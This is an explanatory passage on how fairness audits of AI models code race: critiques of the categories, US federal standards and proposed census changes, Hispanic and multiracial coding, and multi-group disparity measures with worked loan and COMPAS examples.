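Adding categories partly answers the complaint about coarseness. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) reports that coding race only as Black or white would have left out 11% of Americans in 2023, and more categories would include them. But *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), a study of face image datasets, argues that no number of racial categories will properly describe people who are multiracial or whose appearance is ambiguous. A "two or more races" box puts a person with Black and white parents in the same group as someone with Asian and American Indian parents.

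If the column measures the wrong aspect of race, adding more values doesn't fix it. A column filled in by a sheriff would still record the sheriff's classification if it had twenty values. More values can make the problem easier to see, though. In the veterans' records, observers classified as non-white 90.3% of the people who did not describe themselves as white, so a white and non-white coding looks fairly reliable. Most of the mistakes about Asian and American Indian veterans show up only when those groups have their own values.

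Benthall and Haynes argue that computer scientists treat "Black" and "white" as neutral names for kinds of people, when the two have always been positions ranked by status. The one-drop rule, for example, kept the rights of white people from anyone with a Black ancestor. The usual fairness measures don't account for this ranking. Under equalized odds, the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates would be the same failure if white defendants had the higher rate. Hanna and colleagues object that such measures treat groups as interchangeable and are meant to equalize results regardless of how differently society treats the people in them.

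Adding categories doesn't restore this information. A binary coding with a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group records a ranking, though it ranks everyone in the merged group alike. Six unordered values record no ranking. Neither coding shows how the inequality came about.

On this view, a researcher should study the treatment that produces the difference. Hanna and colleagues point to work by Rashida Richardson and others on 13 places where police used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That finding did not require a race column. The argument also complicates causal claims, because it is hard to say what it would mean to change a person's race without changing the rest of their life.

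### Proposals to replace or rethink the categories

Benthall and Haynes argue that a system will learn and repeat existing inequality if it ignores race, but will reinforce the idea that racial categories are natural if it uses them. They propose looking for segregated groups in the data without using racial labels.

Ordinary measures of segregation need those labels. The best known is the dissimilarity index:

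D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the white and Black populations of neighborhood i, and W and B are the totals for the whole area. If a town has two neighborhoods, and one holds 80% of its white residents and 30% of its Black residents, D is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. A value of 0 means both groups are spread across neighborhoods in the same proportions, and 1 means they share no neighborhood.

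The replacement uses unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without being told the categories:

1. Describe each person by yes-or-no features related to appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Add up the features for each neighborhood and put the totals on a common scale.
3. Find the combination of features that varies most between neighborhoods (the first principal component).
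4. Score each person on this combination and divide people at a threshold.

The resulting "race-like" groups would replace race in a fairness method. A similar procedure would use pairs of people linked in a social network instead of neighborhoods. Benthall and Haynes did not build or test either version, and they acknowledge that the groups might not match anything people recognize as race. In that case, a critic could say the method fails to address racial inequality, though Benthall and Haynes would still consider a newly found form of segregation a useful discovery. One threshold on one component produces two groups, so an analyst would need more thresholds or components to avoid another binary coding. The method also needs data on appearance, perhaps from photographs, and collecting it would be far more intrusive than asking people to check a box on a form.

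Their other, more modest proposal is that anyone who publishes racial data should note who assigned each label, when and in what circumstances. Such a note would have contained the answer that Larson could not give.

Hanna and colleagues share much of this criticism but call replacing race with inferred groups "a grave error". People still sort one another by race, so a measure that avoids race misses part of what it should detect. A measure based on residential segregation may also be little use for studying courts, schools or hiring. The public would probably read the inferred groups as races anyway, as many customers of genetic testing companies read their ancestry results.

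Hanna and colleagues advise researchers to keep racial categories but handle them with more care. In their view, researchers should first ask whether they need to divide the data by race at all, and should start from the injustices that affected groups describe. They should choose the dimension of race that fits the outcome, collect more than one measure where they can, and explain their choice. Simple categories can still be informative. Hanna and colleagues cite Howell and Emerson's comparison of five ways to measure race, in which the method using five self-reported categories explained the most variation in income, housing and health inequality in the United States.

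In *Position: The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning has exported American race categories to places where they don't fit, particularly Europe, where race categories are not commonly used. They also object that these categories erase the experience of mixed-race people. They would replace categorical race with measures of the traits that drive discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality. Affected communities and experts in the field would help choose the traits.

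Recording skin tone or language instead of race does more than adding categories to address the complaint that datasets measure the wrong aspect of race. A face recognition system responds to an image, so skin tone is more directly related to its possible errors than a census category is. Skin tone can also reveal differences within a category. Benthall and Haynes cite several studies in which schools and courts treated lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned ones. But datasets seldom record these traits. The COMPAS file has no column for either, so an analyst who dropped race from it would have nothing to replace it with.

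### The case for keeping racial categories

Nobody can count racial discrimination without racial categories. COMPAS did not use race as an input, and ProPublica could find the disparity in its scores only because the sheriff had recorded race separately. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Federal health officials asked for the race of everyone who was treated for symptoms, but many state and local agencies left it out. These gaps largely hid the particular risks to Black, Indigenous and Latino people until the data improved. Andrus and Villeneuve are still wary of collecting such data because it can expose people to surveillance, and they note that interviews and other small-scale research can also uncover unequal treatment. Such methods can show that a problem exists but not how large it is across a whole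 population.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) argues that not measuring race would leave important biases in AI systems undetected. It describes a system, already in large-scale use, that estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group and adds privacy protections, so the operator can compare groups without exposing individuals' sensitive data. This addresses the fear of misuse, but the estimates can still be wrong in the ways that Xin and colleagues found.

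Another reply is that coarse categories can be right when the treatment being studied is also coarse. The Naturalization Act of 1790 opened citizenship to any immigrant who was a "free white person", so a study of its effects would have good reason to compare white people with everyone else. Wang gives a modern example. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used only Black and white women and men when she introduced the idea of intersectionality, because those were the four groups her argument needed. This reply justifies a two-group coding only when the analyst can name the treatment that divided people that way. It also leaves the problem of measurement, because even a two-group law needed judges to decide who belonged in which group. In 1923 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, on the ground that he was Caucasian but not white.

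*The Racial Disparity Politics of Biomedical Research* argues that finer labels don't cure the faults of broad ones, because splitting up racial categories in medical research only produces new categories, which people then treat as if each had its own essence. An analyst who divides "Asian" into ten national groups may find ten different rates of an illness and attribute them to the groups themselves, when income or housing would explain them better. Andrus and Villeneuve warn of the same mistake with any demographic category, because a table of group differences can lead readers to ask what is different about the people rather than how others have treated them. The traits that Doh and colleagues prefer also carry this risk. Hanna and colleagues support using skin tone to test face analysis systems, but they caution against sorting people by facial measurements, which has a long history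 in physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from faces.

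## Choosing and documenting the categories

Fine and coarse categories can both mislead, so no list of races suits every fairness test. An analyst can work toward a suitable list in six steps. Most of the examples come from a test of pretrial risk scores such as COMPAS.

1. Name the harm under study, such as people staying in jail because their scores were too high. Bogen (2024), in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, separates harm to real people from bias in how a system represents people, as when an image search for "CEO" returns mostly men. A test for harm to people usually needs some information about their race, while a test of representations can use labeled photos or invented names.
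2. Ask which aspect of race drives the harm. A police officer acts on perceived race, while an employer reading an application may react to a surname.
3. List the groups that could be affected differently, before looking at the race column. For a Florida court, the list might include Black Hispanic defendants.
4. See what the data can support: which of these groups they identify, who assigned the labels and how many people each group contains.
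5. Decide whether to merge, filter or collect more. Merging makes sense for groups that the harm affects in the same way. Filtering makes sense when a group falls outside the question, but the results then don't apply to that group. If an important group is missing, the analyst can ask people directly or link a second dataset that records it.
6. Record the decision, the reason for it and the number of people it affects.

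The order matters because most datasets come with a race column, and an analyst who starts there will test only the groups in it. When the data can't support conclusions about a group and nobody can collect more, the analyst has to narrow the study's conclusion. The COMPAS file has eleven Native American defendants, too few to establish whether the tool treats Native Americans fairly, and a study should state this.

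### The US federal standard

For US data, the obvious starting point is the list of categories that federal agencies must use when they collect data on race. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal statistics, issued this standard in 1977 and has revised it twice. The versions below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) and from OMB (2024).

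| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories other than Hispanic | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | Asian and Pacific Islander become two categories | Middle Eastern or North African becomes a category |
| Hispanic origin | Separate from race | Separate from race | One of seven equal categories |
| Middle Eastern and North African people | White | White | Their own category |
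| People of several races | One category, the one closest to how their community sees them | May select several | May select several |

The standard datasets reflect older versions of the list. Adult's joint category for Asian and Pacific Islander people matches the 1977 list, while Folktables gives the two groups separate codes, as in the 1997 list. A 2005 law also requires the census and the American Community Survey to offer "Some Other Race".

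The 2024 version is still in force in late 2026, but its future is uncertain. OMB (2025) confirmed that it remained in effect and gave agencies six more months to comply, until September 28, 2029. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials might not use the new categories. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit plans for the change.

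Some agencies have already revised their surveys, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The Census Bureau had planned to revise the American Community Survey in 2027. In May 2026 it announced that the survey would use the 1997 standard instead, according to TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). Folktables tasks built from that year's data will therefore still count Middle Eastern and North African people as white.

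In September 2026 the Census Bureau also proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census itself, starting in 2030. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and describes race as immaterial for this purpose. Public comment closed on November 2 with 149,928 submissions, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal. The bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by April 1, 2027.

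Grossi (2026) notes in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* that the proposal would not remove demographic questions from the American Community Survey. But most surveys depend on the census to check that their samples represent the population. BISG, which estimates race from surnames and addresses, also relies on census counts by race, and its surname figures would grow out of date. Researchers who study hiring could also lose employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers, which cover about 50 million people. In July the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to advance a plan to end those reports.

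### Three ways to code Hispanic origin

Hispanic people can be of any race, so an analyst has to decide how to combine Hispanic origin with race. The simplest coding makes Hispanic one value of the race column, as in COMPAS. Everyone then has exactly one value, which many fairness methods need. According to OMB, most US civil rights reports in practice also count a Hispanic person only as Hispanic and give a race only for everyone else.

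Coding all Hispanic people as one group, whatever their race, suits harms that follow from a Spanish surname or accent, but it hides racial differences within the group. A Black Hispanic defendant, for example, is not counted as Black. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) cites research finding that darker-skinned Latinos faced anti-Black discrimination from both white people and other Latinos.

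Recording Hispanic origin in a separate column from race lets an analyst compare Black Hispanic people with white Hispanic people. But many Hispanic people don't see themselves in the list of races. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of Hispanic people either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone, so an analyst can learn very little about them from the race column.

The 2024 standard combines the two questions into one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and lets people select every answer that applies. Someone who selects only "Hispanic or Latino" has given a complete answer. When the Census Bureau tested a combined question in 2015 in 1.2 million homes, far fewer Hispanic people chose "Some Other Race".

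Critics feared that the combined question would undercount Afro-Latinos because many would select only "Hispanic or Latino". The 2015 test found no significant difference between the two formats in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos. In later interviews, however, about half of the Afro-Latino participants selected only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, although they had also selected "Black or African American" when they signed up. The test was far larger than the interview study and is better evidence about totals. If both findings hold, the older format may miss as many Afro-Latinos as the new one.

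Anyone collecting new data should store every answer a person selects. An analyst can reduce several answers to one value later, but can't recover them from a single value.

### People who name several groups

OMB describes three ways to present data on people who select more than one category.

| Coding | A Black and white person counts as | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group the person names | Black, and also white | Each group includes everyone who might face the harm | Groups overlap, and shares add up to more than 100% |
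| A group for each common combination | Black and white | Keeps particular combinations visible | Produces many small groups |
| One multiracial group | Multiracial | Gives each person one value, with few groups | Puts people with little in common together |

Using a single multiracial group can also shrink other groups. OMB warns that the multiracial group may include over half of the people who identify as American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. OMB therefore tells agencies to use this coding only alongside one of the other two.

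Counting people in every group they name can shrink the measured disparity without making the tool any fairer. Suppose a file has high scores for 60 of the 100 people who are only Black, 30 of the 100 who are only white and 9 of the 20 who are both. Among people who name one race, the high-score rates are 60% and 30%, a disparity of 30 points. If the other 20 people count in both groups, the rates become 57.5% (69 of 120) and 32.5% (39 of 120), and the disparity falls to 25 points.

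Overlapping groups suit a study of discrimination that anyone with visible Black ancestry may face. Some software accepts only one race per person, but an analyst can work around this by running a separate comparison for each group, such as everyone who selected Black against everyone who did not.

The wording of a form also affects how many people are recorded as multiracial. OMB's advisers wanted to add the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group." When researchers tested it, considerably fewer people selected more than one group, so OMB left it out. Labels from an AI model can have a similar effect. Mickel cites research in which a model was more likely to label multiracial people as members of a minority group than of the majority.

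### Middle Eastern and North African people

When a dataset counts Middle Eastern and North African people as white, an audit can't detect whether a model performs badly for them. Mickel adds that many of them don't see themselves as white and that their experiences differ from those of people with European ancestry. Nearly all the public comments OMB received on the subject supported a separate category, though a few people objected that some members of the group consider themselves white.

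The group's boundaries are harder to settle. Some commenters wanted the category to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people. But in the 2015 test, only 12.6% of Armenian respondents, 8.0% of Sudanese respondents and no Somali respondents chose it when the form offered it. Most Armenians chose White, while most Somalis and Sudanese chose Black or African American.

An analyst with older data can sometimes build an approximate group from birthplace or ancestry, both of which the American Community Survey records. That group would include people who would have chosen another category, so the analyst should mention birthplace or ancestry in the label.

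### "Other" and merged groups

The label "Other", like "non-white", covers different people in different datasets. In COMPAS it may include Pacific Islanders and multiracial people, while in the census many Latinos choose "Some Other Race".

OMB tells agencies that must combine small categories to list them in the label instead of writing "other". An analyst who merged the two smallest groups in COMPAS would call the result "Asian or Native American". That merger would still be a poor choice, because seven of the 31 Asian defendants and eight of the 11 Native American defendants had medium or high scores, and the combined rate of 36% describes neither group. The analyst could instead publish the two counts separately without drawing conclusions from them. The 343 people already recorded as "Other" have to stay there, because the file doesn't give a more specific race or ethnicity for them.

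Mickel tested how much the makeup of a merged group can matter. She trained the same kind of simple model on COMPAS six times, without race as an input, and varied which racial groups were in the training data. In some versions, for example, the "non-white" group contained only Hispanic defendants, and in others it also contained people recorded as "Other".

Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, but the share of Hispanic reoffenders whom the model identified ranged from 35.6% to 46.7%. These percentages fit a test set with 45 Hispanic reoffenders, so the range amounts to a difference of five people. Some of the mixtures were also unlikely, since the "non-white" groups contained no Black defendants. The experiment supports recording who belongs to a merged group, but it doesn't reliably estimate the effect.

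### Large groups with internal differences

A precise estimate for a large group can still hide big differences within it. Mickel cites research showing that Chinese Americans have a higher life expectancy than Indian Americans, although both usually count as Asian. Filipino Americans are hard to categorize. Some identify culturally as Latino, schools tend to treat them as Asian, and researchers have coded them both ways.

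OMB's 2024 standard requires agencies to collect more detail by default. Under "Asian", for example, people can select Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean, Japanese or another group. Agencies can ask for an exemption if the benefit doesn't justify the extra work or the risk to privacy. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, so OMB chose the largest groups for its checkboxes. Any extra categories must fit within the seven main ones, so analysts can collect detailed answers and merge them later.

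Black Americans are also a varied group. Most people who commented on whether to identify descendants of people enslaved in the United States supported doing so, and cited differences in income and wealth between them and other Black Americans. Opponents, including some civil rights groups, worried that the change would cause confusion and make the Black population harder to count. OMB left the question for further research.

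The harm under study can help an analyst decide when to split a group. A speech recognition system may work worse for people with certain accents, which is a reason to code Vietnamese and Japanese speakers separately. If a study tests for discrimination by people who can't tell the two groups apart, the single category "Asian" may be enough.

### Two countries with other rules

France does not ask about race in its census. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use objective data but could not be based on race or ethnic origin. French researchers therefore rely largely on the birthplace and nationality of people and their parents. They can use this data to detect unequal treatment of immigrants and their children, but not to identify a Black French citizen whose parents were both born in France.

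A researcher can test some systems without anyone's racial data. Bogen suggests testing résumé-screening software with fictional names common in different communities. Such a test can show whether the software responds differently to those names, but not how many real applicants it has rejected unfairly.

South Africa collects racial data but uses different categories from the United States. A person with African and European ancestry may be "Coloured" in South Africa and Black in the United States. In Australia, people may use "Black" for Aboriginal people. Mickel gives a hypothetical example in which a developer builds a dataset with the Australian meaning and doesn't explain it. Someone testing a model for American courts could then find a column labeled "Black" and reach conclusions about the wrong people. An analyst who moves a dataset between countries therefore has to compare the criteria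 for belonging to each category as well as the category names.

### Skin tone and other measured traits

Researchers can record a measured trait instead of race when the trait itself causes the harm, as skin tone can in face recognition. They often measure skin tone on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used the scale to test commercial programs that guess gender from faces, and found that the programs misclassified darker-skinned women most often.

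Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six skin types into "lighter" and "darker", so a study of skin tone can also end up with a binary coding. But skin types, unlike racial categories, have a natural order, so an analyst who keeps all six can check whether errors rise steadily as skin gets darker.

Skin tone can also help in studies of how appearance affects the treatment of Latinos. Mickel cites research showing that the race Hispanic people report in the US census is a poor guide to their physical features. One reason is that racial terms have different meanings outside the US; people in the Dominican Republic, for example, use "Black" to describe Haitians. Skin tone is still an incomplete measure, because in Latin America hair texture and facial features also affect whether others see someone as Black.

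Skin tone is a poor substitute for race when the harm comes from family or neighborhood history. A lending model that penalizes a formerly segregated neighborhood can harm both light-skinned and dark-skinned Black residents, and a comparison by skin tone could miss the harm.

The trait to record depends on the system. If a plagiarism detector wrongly flags students who learned English as a second language, a researcher should record first language. Bogen suggests comparing ZIP codes when a company wants to look for racial disparities in a recommendation system but has no data on its users' race. That comparison would show differences between places, but would not directly show whether the system disadvantages Black users.

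### Recording the choice with CIRCSheets

Mickel designed CIRCSheets, a form on which people who create or use a dataset or model explain its racial categories. It has five parts:

- the categories and the reasons for them;
- racialization, the process by which people come to have a racial label;
- the cultural setting of the data and any other setting where someone may use them;
- the treatment of multiracial people and of groups such as Latinos that include several races;
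- the backgrounds of the developers and the people they consulted.

She filled in the form for COMPAS. The version below shortens her answers and adds details from ProPublica and Responsibly. Her form has no separate question about records that a later analyst deletes or merges, so the last row adds one, with an example answer.

| Question | Answer for COMPAS |
|---|---|
| What are the categories? | African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American, Other |
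| Why these categories? | No reason given |
| Who decided each person's race? | Unknown; the labels come from the Broward County Sheriff's Office |
| Can a person have several races? | No |
| Where do multiracial people go? | Unknown; perhaps "Other", perhaps one of their races |
| How does Hispanic origin relate to race? | It counts as a race; the rule for Black or white Hispanic people is unknown |
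| Whom do the categories hide? | Middle Eastern and North African people, probably under Caucasian; Pacific Islanders, probably under "Other"; Afro-Latinos |
| What setting do the data come from? | A county in Florida, with scores from 2013 and 2014 |
| Whom did the developers consult? | Unknown |
| What did the analyst change? | Deleted and merged nothing; published only counts for 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants |

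Mickel suggests that the six categories come from the US census. If so, the county treated Hispanic origin differently and left out the Pacific Islander category.

The unknown answers are useful because they limit what an analyst can claim. For example, without knowing how the sheriff's staff coded Black Hispanic defendants, an analyst can't tell whether the disparity between the Black and Hispanic groups is between two separate populations. An outsider completing the form can't fill this gap, since only the county could have recorded the answer.

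Mickel checked the form in conversations with scholars of Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology, which is weaker evidence than a trial with developers. She warns that the form will be less useful if people treat it as one more checklist. OMB already has a related requirement for federal surveys. Agencies must keep records of how they collected each survey's racial data and filled in missing answers, and make those records available to users.

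## Measuring disparity across more than two groups

Merging groups can make a large disparity disappear, even when the analyst documents the merger carefully. Suppose a lender receives 4,000 loan applications:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,000 | 800 | 0.40 |
| Black | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |
| Asian | 800 | 400 | 0.50 |
| Native American | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |

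An analyst who codes race as white and non-white compares the white rate with one rate for the other 2,000 applicants. That rate is the mean of the three groups' rates, weighted by the size of each group:

(1,000 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.50 + 200 × 0.20) / 2,000 = 0.37

The disparity is only 0.03 because the high rate for Asian applicants largely offsets the low rates for Black and Native American applicants. The gap between Asian and Native American applicants is 0.30, ten times as large.

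The merged rate also depends on how many people from each group apply. If 1,400 Asian people had applied instead of 800, with the same approval rate, the non-white rate would be 40% and the disparity between white and non-white applicants would be zero, even though Black applicants would still have a 30% approval rate.

### Five measures for several groups

*Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 fairness measures. It defines demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds for two groups. Each can be extended to more groups in several ways, and the results can differ widely.

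In the table below, r is a group's approval rate and "abs" means absolute value. The overall approval rate is 0.385 (1,540 of 4,000).

| Measure | Formula | Four groups | White and non-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise gap | highest r − lowest r | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Lowest ratio to the highest-rate group | lowest r / highest r | 0.40 | 0.925 |
| Average gap from a reference group (white) | mean of abs(r − white r) | 0.133 | 0.03 |
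| Largest gap between a group and the rest | largest abs(r − r of everyone else) | 0.195 | 0.03 |
| Largest deviation from the overall rate | largest abs(r − overall r) | 0.185 | 0.015 |

Four of these measures start from a separate figure for each group:

| Group | Ratio to the highest rate | Gap from white | Gap from the rest | Deviation from overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.80 | 0 | +0.030 | +0.015 |
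| Black | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.113 | −0.085 |
| Asian | 1.00 | +0.10 | +0.144 | +0.115 |
| Native American | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.195 | −0.185 |

The largest pairwise gap is a common choice. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define demographic disparity for more than two groups. This measure does not reflect differences in rates between the two extremes. If the other groups' approval rates range from 0.20 to 0.50, the Black approval rate could fall from 0.30 to 0.20, or rise to 0.50, and the largest gap would stay at 0.30.

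A ratio shows a large relative difference between two low rates, such as 2% and 4%, but the result depends on which outcome the analyst counts. The lowest ratio is 0.40 for approvals, but 0.625 for rejections (0.50 for Asian applicants against 0.80 for Native American applicants). Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, use a measure called differential fairness that checks both outcomes. For every pair of groups i and j and every outcome y, it requires

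e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome y | group i) / P(outcome y | group j) ≤ e^ε

where a smaller ε means a smaller disparity. The most unequal ratio in the loan example is 0.50 / 0.20, or 2.5, so ε is the natural logarithm of 2.5, about 0.92.

The average gap from a reference group leaves out gaps between the other groups, including the largest one here. It also depends on which group is the reference, rising from 0.133 to 0.20 when Asian applicants are used. The analyst has to average the absolute gaps, because positive and negative gaps cancel. Averaging the signed gaps, weighted by group size, gives −0.03, the same result as merging the groups.

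Comparing each group with everyone else avoids choosing a reference group, but it merges all the other groups into one. For white applicants, that merged group is the non-white group from the binary coding, so their gap is only 0.03.

Deviations from the overall rate understate the disparity for large groups, because these groups pull the overall rate toward their own. A group's deviation equals the gap between its rate and the rate for all other applicants, multiplied by the share of applicants outside the group. White applicants are half of the total, so their deviation is half that gap.

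Some measures also give small groups less weight. Bian and You include one that averages the groups' deviations, weighted by group size, which gives 0.061 for the loan example. A 2018 measure by Kearns and colleagues multiplies each group's deviation by its share of the population. Native American applicants have a lower approval rate than Black applicants, but they score 0.009 on this measure, compared with 0.021 for Black applicants. Weighting by group size makes sense if the aim is to limit the number of people harmed, but it can hide severe treatment of a small group.

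An analyst can avoid much of this by publishing every group's rate and size, which lets readers calculate any of the measures. Summary numbers are still useful. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, point out that a developer may have to choose among hundreds of models and can't easily compare that many tables by eye.

### The four-fifths rule and New York City's ratios

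US employment regulators compared several groups long before fairness researchers did. Under the four-fifths rule, from 1978 federal guidelines, a group's hiring rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Adverse impact, or disparate impact, means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it.

If the loan figures were hiring rates, Black applicants (0.60) and Native American applicants (0.40) would fall below the 0.80 threshold, and white applicants would be exactly on it. If everyone were coded as white or non-white, the ratio would be 0.925 and the employer would pass.

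Fairness researchers often simplify the rule. Bian and You's version divides the rate for the unprivileged group by the rate for the privileged group, so the analyst has to decide in advance which group is privileged. In the loan example, an analyst who chose white applicants would get a ratio of 0.75 for Black applicants instead of 0.60. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule as a maximum difference of 0.2, which is more lenient. If an employer hires 10% of one group and 5% of another, the difference is only 0.05, but the ratio is 0.5.

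A low ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) explains that a screening tool's legality under civil rights law also depends on whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, and she accuses the Trump administration of attacking the protection against disparate impact.

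The 80% rule may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw "decades-old guidelines" on unintentional discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines. Withdrawing them would remove the 80% benchmark but not the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act, which only Congress can repeal.

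New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires similar ratios for automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Employers that use such a tool must get a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. For the loan example, the published race ratios would be 0.80, 0.60, 1.00 and 0.40.

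When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity near the top of the scale. Two groups may have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%, and the employer may interview only applicants in that top 5%.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. The city's rules also let auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. If only 70 Native American people had applied in the loan example, they would have made up 1.8% of the applicants, and the auditor could have left out the lowest ratio.

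The law was still in force in late 2026. In its alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for the law. This forecast is about the agency's work in general, not this law specifically.

### How much finer groups change the result

In ABCFair, Defrance and colleagues measured how the coding affects a disparity in real census data. They trained a model on the Folktables public health insurance task without any fairness correction, then measured that same model's disparities in three ways. The sensitive attributes were sex, age and race.

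| Groups compared | Violation of demographic parity | Violation of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| Sex, age and race, each considered separately | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Combinations of sex, age and race | 0.48 | 0.31 |

These figures are relative deviations. ABCFair divides each group's average predicted score by the average for everyone, subtracts 1 and reports the largest absolute value. A violation of 0.48 therefore means one group's average score was 48% above or below the overall average. The same calculation on approval rates in the loan example gives 0.04 when applicants are coded as white or non-white and 0.48 when they are coded into four groups.

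Sex and age changed along with the race coding, so the increase from 0.046 to 0.48 doesn't isolate the effect of coding race more finely. In the COMPAS comparison, only the race coding changes. Of the 6,172 defendants in the file, 44.6% had a medium or high score. The largest relative deviation from that rate is 0.26 with white and non-white groups and 0.63 with all six races. The largest pairwise gap rises from 17.4 to 52.3 percentage points.

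Splitting a merged group can't reduce the largest gap between groups or the largest deviation from the overall rate, because the merged group's rate always lies between the highest and lowest rates of its members. If an analyst finds a larger disparity after adding categories, the increase measures how much disparity the merged group concealed and doesn't show that the model has become worse.

Small groups can also inflate the increase. The 52.3-point gap in COMPAS is between the eleven Native American defendants and the group recorded as "Other". Without those eleven people, the largest gap would be 37.2 points.

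### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants from every group, and an auditor samples 50 people from each group. Chance alone will make some of the sampled rates higher than others. The gap between the highest and lowest sampled rates averages about 8 percentage points with two groups, 14 with four, 18 with six and 35 with 100. The gap grows because comparing more groups makes it more likely that one sampled rate is unusually high and another unusually low.

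Lum and colleagues tested six summary measures of disparity, including the largest gap, the highest-to-lowest ratio and the average deviation from the mean. In simulations, they divided about 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups and compared each measure's estimate with its true value. The estimates for all six were too high on average, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

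A developer could therefore conclude that a model is less fair by race than by sex only because the data have six races and two sexes. Lum and colleagues warn that exaggerated disparities can also lead developers to correct a model unnecessarily and make it less accurate for everyone.

The problem is worse for equal opportunity and equalized odds than for demographic parity, because the rates used for the first two are calculated from only some of the people in each group.

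### Correcting the estimate for noise

The bias has a simple formula for one measure, the variance between groups. To calculate the variance, an analyst takes each group's distance from the average of the group rates, squares it, adds up the squares and divides by the number of groups minus one. The expected result is

expected variance in the sample = true variance + average of r(1 − r) / n

where r is a group's true rate, n is the number of people sampled from it, and r(1 − r) / n measures the noise in its sampled rate. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise, a correction that statisticians have used since 1954.

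In the loan example, the variance is 0.0167 and the correction removes only 0.0004, because the groups are fairly large. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the correction would remove 0.0036, over a fifth of the variance.

An analyst also needs to know how uncertain the corrected figure is. The usual method is bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the existing data many times and records how much the result varies. But each redraw adds a second layer of noise, so the corrected variance becomes too high again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract noise from both layers. For each redrawn sample, they replace r(1 − r) / n with

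2r(1 − r) / n − r(1 − r) / n²

where r is now the group's rate in that redrawn sample. They tested the method 1,000 times on simulated data with 100 groups of 50 people. A good 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of the tests.

| Method | All groups have the same true rate | True rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 15.4% |
| One correction | 0% | 67.6% |
| Two corrections | 99.7% | 94.9% |

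The correction changed the conclusion in a test on Adult. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes and compared its true positive rates across the five racial groups. The interval excluded zero without the correction, which suggested a real disparity, but included zero with both corrections. The test data included only about 130 American Indian and Eskimo people (0.9%), and only those with high incomes counted toward the true positive rate.

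This result means the data can't rule out equal rates, which is weaker than showing that the rates are equal. The variance also doesn't identify which group fares worst, so it can't replace a table of rates.

### Borrowing information from larger groups

Another remedy is to improve the noisy rates themselves by pooling, which means using data from other groups to estimate each group's rate. A common version takes a weighted average of the group's own rate and the average across groups:

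pooled rate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + noise in the group's rate)

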